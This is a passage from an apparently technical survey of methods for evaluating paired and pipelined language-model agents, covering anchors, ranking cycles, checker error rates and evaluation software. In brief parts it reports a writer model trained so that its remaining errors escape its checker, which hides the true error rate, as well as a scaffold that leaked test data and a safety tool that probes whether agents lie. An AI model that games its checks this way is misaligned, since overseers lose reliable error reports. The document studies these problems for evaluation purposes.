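Continuous scores can be less noisy, but one bad run may still distort a small sample. Ramesh and colleagues had a team of five Grok-3-minis play the same Hanabi deck ten times with their simplest prompt. The average score was 12.2 out of 25, but it would have been 13.2 without one game that ended early with a score of 3. Ten games are too few to show whether such a collapse is a fluke or happens in a tenth of all games.

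New scenarios are often a better use of money than more repetitions. Suppose a pair's true score varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 points, and its measured score varies between runs of the same scenario with a standard deviation of 20. With 20 scenarios and ten runs of each, the estimate of the pair's average across scenarios of the same kind has a 95% margin of error of 7.1 points. Doubling the runs per scenario would double the cost and reduce the margin only to 6.9 points. Running 40 scenarios five times each would cost the same as the original plan and reduce it to 5.4. Using several scenarios also shows whether an interaction effect is stable or specific to one scenario, such as a laptop sale.

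Every pair should get the same scenarios and, where chance plays a part, the same random draws, so that a hard scenario lowers all the scores together and affects the comparisons less. Ramesh and colleagues, for example, gave every model the same shuffled decks.

### When no ranking fits

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their games, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 60%. Each model wins half of its games overall, so the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, would give all three the same rating and predict an even contest every time. Each prediction would be off by ten percentage points, however many games the models played. Any ranking based on one number per model has the same problem, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's.

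A model's rank in the league table also depends on which other models enter. If two more models that play just like C join, B wins 55% of its games and A wins 45%, although neither has changed.

Results from a 2024 contest may contain a cycle of this kind. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams submitted agents for text simulations in which characters haggle over fruit, organise a strike or negotiate an alliance between villages. Every agent used the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, so the contest compared only the scaffolds that the teams supplied, but the problem of ranking them is the same.

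Smith and colleagues ranked the agents by Elo and by several voting rules. One voting rule, Copeland's method, counts how many rivals each agent outperforms head to head, with half a point for a tie. Among 26 agents, including a baseline from the organisers, the winner outperformed all 25 others, and the next two had 23 points each. If the results fitted a single order, two agents tied for second place would have 23.5 points each. So the results must include a cycle or a set of ties that doesn't fit any single order.

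The apparent cycle could easily be noise, since many of the agents were about equally good. Confirming a cycle takes a lot of data because every link has to be confirmed. With 96 games per match-up, a true win rate of 60% passes the usual significance test only about half the time, so a real three-agent cycle with that win rate on each link would pass on all three about one time in eight.

Voting rules can handle cycles, but in different ways. Ranked Pairs accepts the most decisive results first and ignores any later result that would complete a cycle. Maximal lotteries can divide first place among several agents. In the first round of the contest's evaluation, an entry called super_agent came third on Elo, second under repeated maximal lotteries, sixth under Copeland's method and joint first under Ranked Pairs. These rankings are hard to reconcile with Smith and colleagues' claim that the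 same three agents were strongest under every method.

### Full, sparse and anchor designs

There are two main ways to run fewer pairs. A sparse design tests only some combinations, chosen so that every model meets several others in both roles. An anchor design pairs every model with the same few partners. The table compares both designs with the full design for the ten models, keeping 20 scenarios, four scaffold combinations and ten repetitions. In the sparse design, each model sells to four others and buys from four. The anchor design uses three anchors from outside the ten, each as both buyer and seller.

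| Design | Pairs | Runs | Extra runs for an eleventh model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 80,000 | 16,800 |
| Sparse | 40 | 32,000 | 6,400 |
| Anchor | 60 | 48,000 | 4,800 |

If each anchor keeps one fixed scaffold, as it probably should, the anchor design needs half as many runs. Its advantage over the full design also grows with the number of models. For thirty models, the full design would need 720,000 runs and the anchor design with three anchors would need 144,000, or 72,000 with fixed scaffolds.

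A sparse design can estimate how good each model is in each role, but not the interaction in a pair that was never run. The TripleR package fills the gaps with estimates based on the averages for each actor and partner, which assumes an interaction of zero. Schönbrodt and colleagues point out that this understates how much interactions matter and overstates the other effects. They removed cells at random in 7,000 simulated analyses and concluded that there is little harm if a group of ten loses fewer than ten of its 90 cells, and that larger groups can lose 20% or more. For ten models, a sparse design that skips more than half of the pairs is well outside that range. Other statistical methods don't fill the gaps, but they can't measure an unobserved interaction either.

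Anchors have a longer history in AI research. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built over 80 tests for agents that learn by trial and error in simple game worlds. Each test combines a game with a "background population" of agents trained in advance. The agents under test, called the focal population, may practise the game beforehand, but not with the background agents. The score is the focal agents' average reward. Leibo and colleagues suggest also recording what the background agents earn, to show whether the focal agents do well at their expense.

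The tests mix focal and background agents in different proportions. Focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode, while a further mode fills every seat with copies of one agent. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for different mixes with the example of self-driving cars, whose maker can't know whether they will be rare on the road or make up most of the traffic. A two-player game can't have a majority and a minority, so a pair test needs only the version with one focal agent and one anchor, plus self-play. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept this scheme, and the Concordia contest applied it to language models.

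In the contest's development phase, entrants could submit agents repeatedly and get scores on published scenarios. The first evaluation round then used scenarios and background characters that the organisers had held back. Several entrants said that their agents had scored much better in the development phase, and Smith and colleagues suspect that the agents were overfitted to the practice scenarios. This risk is a good reason to keep some anchors secret. The organisers' baseline was also informative, as only five agents did significantly better.

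The second evaluation round shows the main weakness of anchors. When the five best submissions and the baseline played one another, the order changed. MegaMind, which had led on Elo, came last, and the agent that had been fourth won. On the usual Elo scale, the first-round ratings implied a 53% chance that MegaMind would beat that agent, while the second-round ratings implied 32%. MegaMind's first-round lead was small enough that it may have been luck, and two rounds can't show how often such reversals happen. But a score against anchors measures only how well a model does with those anchors, so a team that wants to say how new models will treat each other has to run at least some of those pairs directly.

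In the invented table, too, which system is the best seller depends on the choice of anchor. With B as the fixed buyer, A is the best seller at 65. With C as the fixed buyer, B is the best at 65 and A gets 60.

### When an anchor model is retired

An anchor is useful only while it stays the same, and companies regularly withdraw or replace the models they host. Suppose seller X scores 70 against an anchor buyer, P. P's maker then withdraws it, and the team switches to buyer Q. A new seller, Y, scores 64 against Q. The team can't tell from these scores whether Y is worse than X or Q is a tougher partner than P.

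The team could have prepared for this by testing some sellers against both anchors while P was still available. Suppose three sellers averaged 66 with P and 58 with Q. Adding the eight-point difference to Y's score gives an estimated 72 against P, slightly better than X. This correction assumes there is no interaction, meaning that every seller loses the same number of points when the buyer changes. If the three sellers lost 2, 8 and 14 points, Y's score against P might plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 78, so Y could be better or worse than X. Each further replacement adds more error. If one switch adds an uncertainty of 4 points, four independent switches add about 8.

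Once P is gone, its old transcripts remain, but nobody can run it against a new seller or check a surprising result. Any test that used P then fails the condition that an independent team must be able to get the same score. Replacing a model but keeping its name is worse in one respect, because scores may shift without anyone noticing. Entrants in the Concordia contest complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which disrupted the baselines they had been using.

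A model with downloadable weights is a safer anchor, since no company can withdraw the copies that teams already hold. Gemma 2 is one, so other researchers can still rerun the Concordia agents. But such an anchor becomes outdated. Smith and colleagues report that Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce meaningful output even in 2024, and newer sellers might all take such a buyer's whole budget and get the same score. A team could combine a scripted buyer that never changes, two or three downloadable models and one current hosted model. It could then replace one at a time, after testing the same group of sellers against both the old partner and the new one. Rerunning the scripted buyer against each hosted anchor every month would also help reveal unannounced changes to the hosted model.

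## Testing pipelines in which one model's output feeds another

When one of the shop's models writes a purchase order and another checks it, the checker receives a document and usually can't get clarification from the first model. This makes a pipeline easier to test than a negotiation in one respect, because an evaluator can save the document and give it unchanged to a different checker. But if the order leaves out a free charger that the seller promised, a later step that receives only the order can't restore it.

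### How an early error travels

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) followed errors through a pipeline that writes financial reports. One model extracted figures from company filings, the next calculated changes and ratios, another wrote the report and the last reviewed it without seeing the filings. After the first step, a program altered 346 figures, for instance by raising or lowering dollar amounts by 15–40%. GPT-4o, which also had no access to the filings, spotted 72.0% of the altered figures in the first model's output but only 50.9% in the final report. A wrong cost figure is fairly easy to question on its own, but a checker has to work backwards to find it once it has been turned into a statement such as "costs rose 8.3%".

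Part of that fall may have a harmless cause, since nobody can spot an altered figure that the writer left out of the report. In a second version of the pipeline, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 60.7% of the altered figures reached the final report even without added checks.

Singh and Pawar then added a number-matching program. When it ran only at the end, 58.4% of the errors survived, compared with 16.2% when it ran after every handoff. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the checks at the handoffs passed corrections to the next model, while the check at the end could only flag errors. An end check that could also correct the report might have done much better.

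Errors can also take several steps to show in less orderly systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first symptom. An evaluator who reads only the last exchange will often blame the wrong model.

### Writers, planners and routers

The purchase order passes through a writer and a checker, probably the simplest useful pipeline. In another common form, a planner divides a task and workers carry out the parts. Map-reduce works this way, and it lowered models' accuracy in Gringras's study, partly because the answer options got lost. A planner's mistake can be hard to see because the combined result may be wrong even when every worker does its part correctly.

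In a third form, a router reads each request and chooses a specialist model to handle it. To find out whether the router chose well, an evaluator also has to run the request through the other specialists. In a cascade, a cheap model answers every request first, and a checker sends doubtful answers on to a more expensive model. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies cascades in which the expensive model often also does the checking.

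### What to record at each handoff

A protocol needs to record which model does what, in which order and in which software. In *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) built the same multi-agent designs in three software frameworks, each with three models. On a set of travel tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest of the three models in one framework (90.4%) and lowest in another (59.5%). They warn that such scores are noisy, but a 31-point gap is large enough to justify recording the framework.

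The record also needs the exact text that each model passed on. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, ran the same models in the same order with two kinds of handoff. In the simple version, each model passed on the question and a one-letter answer. The other version checked each output and put it into a consistent format. With a Claude Sonnet model in all three roles, accuracy on programming questions rose from 61.4% to 97.6%, while accuracy on logic questions hardly moved. A report that merely listed the models and their roles would describe both versions equally well. (Barrak's methods section names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and his results tables name Claude Sonnet 4, so even the model is uncertain.)

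If the scaffold shortens or summarises text between steps, the log should keep both versions. Otherwise an evaluator can't tell whether the checker overlooked the free charger or never received the sentence about it. The protocol should also state whether a model may query the previous step, which would turn part of the pipeline back into a conversation. *AgentAsk* (2025) recommends such queries for doubtful values.

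The rule for handling unreadable replies matters in pipelines, as it does in negotiations. *MASLab* (2025) analysed the errors of one multi-agent system, AgentVerse, running on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a mathematics benchmark, 57% of the failures came from badly formatted output. Retries might have fixed many of those runs, so testers need to log every attempt and the reason for it.

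Whether the checker sees the original task also matters. A checker can notice a missing item if it sees the customer's request, but with only the order it can check little more than whether the order makes sense. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested three reviewing models with and without the request. Withholding it raised the two weaker models' scores by 2.2 and 3.0 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.2. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the pattern changes depending on how 14 failed calls are scored. In the original records, they were counted as reviews that had found nothing.

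### Two checkers with the same accuracy

Suppose the shop's writer produces 1,200 purchase orders and gets 120 of them (10%) wrong. If a checker misses 20% of those errors and staff correct the rest, 24 wrong orders (2%) go out. If it misses 60%, 72 (6%) go out, three times as many. Testing the two models separately may not reveal this difference.

Suppose the shop is choosing between checkers X and Y. X misses 20% of errors of every kind. Like the writer, Y tends to apply a discount to each laptop when the seller meant it for the whole order, so it misses 70% of discount errors but only 10% of other errors. The shop first tests both checkers on 1,200 orders from many writers, then uses them on its own writer's orders.

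| | Discount errors | Other errors | X misses | Y misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test orders | 20 | 100 | 4 + 20 = 24 | 14 + 10 = 24 |
| Own writer's orders | 100 | 20 | 20 + 4 = 24 | 70 + 2 = 72 |

If each checker also wrongly rejects 54 of the 1,080 correct test orders, both score 93.5%. The writer's accuracy is 90% whichever checker follows it. The separate scores are therefore the same for both pairs, and the gap between 2% and 6% appears only when the shop runs the writer and checker together. Under the earlier formula for splitting a pair's score into parts, this gap would count as an interaction effect.

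The retry rule changes these figures slightly. Suppose that the writer redoes each rejected order until the checker accepts it, with the same chance of error every time. Then 2.3% of accepted orders are wrong with X and 6.6% with Y. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, turned this calculation into a measure for pairs, which they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − writer's own accuracy

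X's gain is 7.7 points and Y's is 3.4. An evaluator can estimate this gain from a single round of checking. Lu and colleagues compared the estimate with the results of actual retries for 144 combinations of writer and checker, and it predicted the real improvement better when they allowed ten attempts than three.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models agree when they are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more. So did more accurate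 models from different companies, as in Goel and colleagues' study. Choosing a strong checker from another company therefore does not guarantee that its mistakes will be independent of the writer's.

The 60% covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it is not the share of errors a checker would miss. Suppose a checker answers every question itself and accepts only answers that match its own. If it also gets wrong half of the questions the writer failed, and chooses the writer's wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the writer's errors. If it chose its wrong answers at random, it would miss 17%.

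Using random choice as the baseline overstates how unusually alike two models are, because almost all models tend to pick certain wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this in a comparison of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, it used the other 36 models to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen. Pairs still shared more errors than expected, by roughly 14% of the largest possible excess. This stricter figure is better for judging whether two models are unusually alike, but the raw figure matters more to someone running a pipeline, because a wrong answer that every model tends to pick will also get past the checker.

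Results from other kinds of task are mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had newer models check agents' work against written criteria. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 had an average error overlap of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

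An overlap between two checkers' errors means little without their error rates. If overlap is defined as shared errors as a fraction of all the errors either model made, two checkers with unrelated mistakes would overlap by about 5% when each erred on 10% of the items, and by about 18% when each erred on 30%.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested whether checkers miss their own kind of mistake. They saved six models' wrong answers to questions about medical images, then had all six models judge every answer without knowing which model had written it. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even after Jin and colleagues adjusted for lenient checkers and for errors that were hard to spot. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. For a checker that accepts half of other models' errors, that would mean accepting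 70% to 90% of its own. The models were small and the images difficult, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, with larger gains when the checker came from a different model family.

Song's results seem to conflict with this. In a fresh session, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own code and documents about as well as GPT-5.4 reviewed them, with no significant difference. But the 150 errors were planted rather than made by Claude unprompted, so the test was unlikely to reveal a shared blind spot. The records of Claude's reviews also contain no raw output. One review by each model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4's ability as much as from its being a different model.

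A checker built on the writer's own model can still be useful if it has other evidence to check against. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives as examples looking up a source and comparing several attempts at the same task. A checker that looks up the discount in the shop's price list may catch the error even if it would have misread the conversation as the writer did.

### Replacing one component at a time

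If 6% of the shop's orders go out wrong, it will want to know which model to replace. The easiest test is to save the writer's orders and give the same orders to every candidate checker. Jin and colleagues ran a full version of this test, with every model in both roles.

The comparison has to count false alarms as well as missed errors. When Rajput and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check a small model's answers to hard mathematics questions, it missed about 5% of the errors, but it rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong. It therefore rejected about one in seven correct answers. In a cascade, each of these false alarms adds the cost of running the expensive model on a question the small model had already answered correctly.

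Replaying shows how a new checker handles old orders. To see the effect on the final output, the evaluator also has to run the whole pipeline with one model replaced and everything else unchanged. Barrak tested a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, using eight of the 27 possible arrangements of three models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role, accuracy on the logic questions was 85.2%. It fell to 83.4% with Claude as the planner and to 82.3% with GPT-4o as the critic. With only 283 questions, differences this small could be due to chance.

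Barrak also recorded whether each step repaired a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. These counts show harm that the final score can hide, since a critic that repairs 20 answers and spoils 20 leaves the accuracy unchanged. Better instructions might prevent some of that harm while keeping the repairs.

Inserting known errors, as Singh and Pawar did, shows where in the pipeline mistakes get caught or hidden. It also saves the work of finding natural errors, which may be rare. But errors that a program inserts at random are a poor test for blind spots that two models share. If the shop inserted errors in the same mix as its test orders, X and Y would again look equally good. To tell them apart, the shop needs the writer's own errors, which people can find by comparing a sample of orders with the original conversations.

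The last comparison is with the best single model at the same cost. In Barrak's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 92.4% on general reasoning, 99.2% on programming and 84.5% on logic. A pipeline of three Gemini copies correctly answered three more of the 263 general reasoning questions and two more of the 283 logic questions, with no gain in programming. No pipeline that mixed models beat Gemini alone in any of the three areas. Even these small gains may overstate the pipeline's value, because it made three calls per question and the single model made one. A fairer comparison would be with one Gemini that answers three times and takes the most common answer, or that thinks for longer until the costs match. Song matched the number of review calls, which is closer to matching costs, but calls to different models can differ greatly in price.

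### When components adapt to each other

Replacing one component shows what it contributes only if the others behave as before. If the writer revises the order in response to the checker's comments, a new checker will write different comments and get different revisions, so the saved orders are valid only for the first round. Like tuned negotiators, a writer tuned to the old checker may do badly with a new one.

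Training can make this much worse. Suppose the shop trains its writer on the errors that Y catches, and the training removes all of those errors but no others. The writer's error rate falls from 10% to 6%, but Y misses every error that remains. If the shop measures errors by Y's rejections, it will find none, although 6% of its orders are still wrong. X would let through errors in only 1.2% of orders. Y now lets through five times as many errors as X, up from three times as many before the training, although neither checker has changed.

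Rajput and colleagues tried such training on a Qwen writer with seven billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the checker. By the checker's count, the error rate stayed near 3%, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The experiment rests on a single training run, and it doesn't reproduce the process described above because the writer got worse at the task. It does show that a pipeline's own error figures can be far below the true rate.

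Rajput and colleagues also found that a checker's miss rate can vary widely from one writer to another, even without training. GPT-4o-mini missed 12% of the errors made by the smallest Qwen model and 55% of those made by a model 28 times larger. They think stronger models make subtler mistakes. The pipeline with the stronger writer isn't necessarily worse, because a stronger writer usually makes fewer errors. But an evaluator who upgrades the writer has to measure the checker's miss rate again.

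When the components of a pipeline can adapt, a protocol could include two tests. The first would replace one model and keep everything else frozen. The second would replace the same model and then allow a fixed budget for retuning the rest. Scoring either test requires correct answers from outside the pipeline.

### Sorting failures by cause

Teams can compare pipelines in more detail if they label failures in the same way. The best-known set of labels comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), who studied seven multi-agent frameworks in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 logs and grouped them into faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents and poor checking of the result. Three raters who labelled 15 of the logs agreed with a kappa of 0.88. To cover 1,642 logs, the researchers used a model whose labels agreed with human labels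 with a kappa of 0.77.

Those figures are high for such a difficult judgement, but 15 logs is a small sample for 14 labels, and some labels must have come up rarely, if at all. The scheme also has gaps. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied it to three failed forecasts. In one, the later steps of a pipeline never checked that the earlier evidence had any substance, which fits the category of poor checking. In another, agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, which did not fit any single label well.

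In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues built a newer scheme from 3,211 failed debates between open-weight models. Three people labelled each of 200 debates. Their labels overlapped by 0.82 for six broad categories and 0.73 for the finer ones, where 1 means identical sets of labels. Unlike kappa, this measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, so these scores can't be compared with Cemri and colleagues' figure.

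Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer, which makes their study more informative than one of failures alone. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the successful debates and 35% of the failed ones. Agents stuck to a wrong framing of the problem in 8% of the successful debates and 60% of the failed ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that failing to correct mistakes matters more than making them. That is partly true by definition, since a debate that starts with a wrong answer and ends with the right one must have corrected it. The agents could also answer one another over several rounds, which the models in a pipeline usually can't, so a pipeline may depend more on getting the first step right.

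Many failures leave no obvious trace for an evaluator to label. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that 75% of failures in its tests produced plausible but unusable output without any error message, and that judge models disagreed about the causes even when given the same output and the correct answer. A failure may also have more than one cause. In 26 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a second, unrelated fault contributed. A form that records only one cause per run would omit the other, and a team that fixed the recorded fault might see the pipeline fail again.

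## Software and result formats for a shared protocol

If one team tests GPT-5.2 selling laptops to Gemini-3-Pro and a second team wants to check the result, both need software that runs the negotiation in the same way and a shared file format for recording the settings and outcome. Several free tools do part of this work, though their developers designed them mainly for single agents.

### Inspect and Petri

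Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The user supplies a dataset of test items, the steps for getting an answer from the model and a rule for scoring the answer. Inspect then runs the test and writes a log. According to *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), the log includes the model, software package versions, generation settings and the messages for each test item. If a judge model did the scoring, the log can also include the judge's name and prompt.

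Inspect therefore standardises how a test runs and what gets saved, and leaves the scenarios, prompts, roles and grading to the user. Other projects build on it. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for science agents, counts an agent's tools as standard only if the test supplies them through Inspect.

Emde and colleagues, who built MASEval, object that Inspect has no concept of several cooperating agents, which makes it hard to trace each agent separately. They are comparing Inspect with their own tool, but an extension of Petri shows that the gap is real and that programmers can fill it.

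Petri is an automated safety-testing program that runs on Inspect. Anthropic released it, and Meridian Labs now maintains it. The user describes a test in ordinary language, such as "see whether a shop's agent lies about its costs". A model called the auditor invents the scenario, writes the prompts for the model under test (the target) and makes up the replies from the target's tools. A judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on several measures.

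The extension lets one auditor handle several targets. The auditor has a separate message channel to each target and two extra tools, one for choosing which target to address and one for passing a message from one target to another. Only one agent is active at a time. The user sets how many targets there are and which of them may communicate, for instance as a boss with subordinates or a group of equals. In the developers' example, three equals must agree on a sensitive decision within 40 turns, and the judge assesses each target separately.

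Judging the buyer and seller separately suits a laptop sale, since a lie by the seller shouldn't lower the buyer's score. A team that also wanted to know the joint gain would have to add a scoring rule for it. The auditor improvises, which is useful for discovering behaviour that nobody thought to test but makes comparison harder, because the seller may face a different situation every time. To compare pairs, a team could save the prompts from one audit and reuse them for every pair. The auditor also relays the messages, so the team would need to check the logs for reworded offers.

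### Connecting finished agents

A company that sells a negotiating agent may want to test it exactly as customers use it, without rebuilding it for each benchmark. AgentBeats, an evaluation platform, allows this by using an agent as the evaluator. This "assessor" sends out tasks, collects results and calculates scores. The agents under test connect to it through two open standards.

The first is A2A (agent-to-agent), a standard from Google that AgentBeats uses to assign and manage tasks. The second is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. According to *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026), an agent using MCP sends a request through a client to a server, which fetches the information and returns it in a structured form. In a test where a buyer and seller negotiate over a laptop, the assessor could use A2A to start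 the seller's agent and deliver the buyer's offers, and the seller's agent could use MCP to look up the laptop's cost.

A shared standard would mainly save programming work. An agent tested on ten benchmarks may need ten adaptations, but an agent that supports A2A could join all ten tests once their assessors also support it. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026), which uses the AgentBeats approach, makes the same argument. The saving would be larger for tests of pairs, because ten agents would need 45 connections if each pair needed its own, compared with ten under a shared standard.

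A2A and MCP leave the rules of the test to the assessor, so two assessors could follow both standards in the laptop sale and still give the same pair of agents different scores. An outside assessor may also be unable to see a finished agent's system prompt or how many tokens the agent used.

AgentBeats claims built-in support for tests with several agents. Its undated documentation describes much of the platform, including hosting and public leaderboards, as a goal, so it is unclear how much already exists. The standards also change. MCP got a new specification on 28 July 2026, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the most significant change to MCP since its launch. A record of a pair test should therefore include the versions of A2A and MCP that the agents used.

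Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar propose another interface, ECP, through which an agent gives an evaluator its answer, its tool calls and any information that is safe to share. The evaluator could then check whether a seller had looked up the true cost of $700 before claiming to have paid $880. They describe ECP as work in progress and have not yet done the testing that would justify adopting it.

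### Comparing whole systems with MASEval

MASEval, the library behind Emde and colleagues' comparison of multi-agent software, comes closest to a general program for running pair tests. To connect an agent, a user writes a small adapter with two functions, one that runs the agent and one that retrieves its messages. MASEval then sets up the scenario, runs the agents, collects the logs, calculates the scores and writes a report that includes software versions. Each agent has its own message history, so an evaluator can check whether a buyer agent received a particular offer. The program also distinguishes errors by an agent from faults in the test environment.

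Across the six sets of tasks in that three-by-three comparison, the best and worst scores differed by an average of 14.2 percentage points when only the model changed and 12.4 points when only the framework changed. Emde and colleagues conclude that the framework matters about as much as the model when the models have similar ability.

The comparison probably makes the two look more alike than they are. The best and worst of three noisy scores will differ even if there is no real difference between them, which raises both averages. The experiment was also designed to exclude large gaps in ability.

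In the smolagents framework, which requires a tool call at every step, GPT-5-mini kept asking the simulated user for clarification. After it reached the limit on questions, it repeated the same call up to 23 times. Other models didn't do this in smolagents, and GPT-5-mini didn't do it in the other frameworks. Emde and colleagues write that GPT-5-mini scored lowest on these business tasks in smolagents, but their table shows this only for travel tasks. On mortgage tasks, it scored 85.8% in smolagents and 73.7% and 76.7% in the other two frameworks.

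The experiment's security tests resemble an anchor design because the attacking agent stayed the same while the defending agent's model and framework changed.

MASEval users must choose the prompts, tools, turn order and grading themselves or take them from a benchmark. Its developers acknowledge that this means more work at the start. They have tested it with up to five agents, which is more than pair testing requires. When they reimplemented two benchmarks, the code that connects agents to the test shrank by 83% and 91%.

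### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents HAL, a leaderboard that tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that average, the earlier plan of 80,000 runs for ten negotiating models would cost about $147,000, not counting the extra cost of a second agent.

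HAL's harness accepts any agent that a short Python function can start. It spreads the runs over hundreds of rented computers, records every call to a model and tracks the cost. Different teams can therefore use the same procedure to test a single agent, though each benchmark keeps its own tasks and scoring. A programmer could wrap a buyer and a seller in one function, but HAL would then treat them as one agent, and the programmer would have to write all the rules for their conversation.

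Kapoor and colleagues found several problems that could affect either system in a pair test. Some companies replaced the model behind a name without notice, and services that resell access could supply differently compressed versions of a model under one name. An OpenAI update broke several scaffolds by removing a setting they relied on. The researchers also searched the logs and found that one customer-service scaffold had leaked test data, so they excluded its results after spending a significant amount on them.

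Others have been able to reuse the HAL data because Kapoor and colleagues published the logs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses a later collection of 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, in which many combinations are missing because agent tests are expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight HAL benchmarks at roughly $800. Negotiation researchers could publish their logs too.

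### A shared format for results

Every Eval Ever is a file format and public database for evaluation results. Its developers belong to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits. Each record describes one test run of one model and has up to five parts:

- where the result came from and who ran the test
- the model and the service or software that ran it
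- the generation settings, such as the token limit
- the scores and how to interpret them
- an optional file with the individual questions, answers and messages

Programs convert logs from Inspect and two other widely used harnesses into this format. By 4 May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

Batzner and colleagues give several examples of why a score needs this background. For example, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in one report and 48.8 in another that used a different harness.

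In another example, even the model's predictions were identical. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and a lower value is better:

perplexity = exp(total prediction loss / number of units)

Some programs calculate perplexity per token and others per word. Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 by the first method and 8.79 by the second, so results from the two methods can't be compared directly. Bargaining scores also can't be compared directly when one study reports discounts and another reports shares of the surplus.

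Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, and compared the old and new results question by question. For one benchmark, the two runs had no questions in common, because a change in the order of the data made the same instructions select different examples. For another, the official records for the Pythia model contained blank answers scored as zero, while the rerun produced answers. Someone repeating a laptop test could end up with different products, or find that the original team had counted blank offers as failed deals.

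The format makes such differences easier to find, but it can't prevent them. It requires only a few fields so that the database can include old and incomplete results. This is sensible for a library of results, but it leaves many gaps. When each of the 31 source formats is given equal weight, only 27% of results include the name of the service that ran the model, and 23% include the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Without the weighting, more than 98% of results lack the service's name. An optional field for the buyer's model might be left empty just as often.

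### One model per record

The bigger obstacle for pair tests is that a record has room for only one model. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the format only partly supports tests with several agents.

EvalEval's *Review summary* for version 0.2.2, which includes a discussion from 16 July 2026, lists 79 open comments and none resolved. The question came up again in this review when one contributor asked how people would submit results from systems in which a router chooses between models or one model delegates to another. The reply was that support for several models is planned for when the developers make the format more modular, "instead of right now". A later version may have added it, so the current release is worth checking before starting a pair study.

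Until then, a team could enter the seller as the model and put the buyer in a catch-all field for additional details. Other people's programs wouldn't check that field for a second model. The team could also submit one record for each side, but anyone counting the records would count every negotiation twice.

Automatic conversion can also hide the fact that a second model wrote some of the messages. The Inspect converter treats user messages as the test's input. If a team logged the sale from the seller's side, with the buyer's offers as user messages, the converted record would present those offers as part of the question.

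### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that combines Every Eval Ever's results with information about models and benchmarks. The site flags missing settings and conflicting scores, and shows whether the developer or an outsider ran a test.

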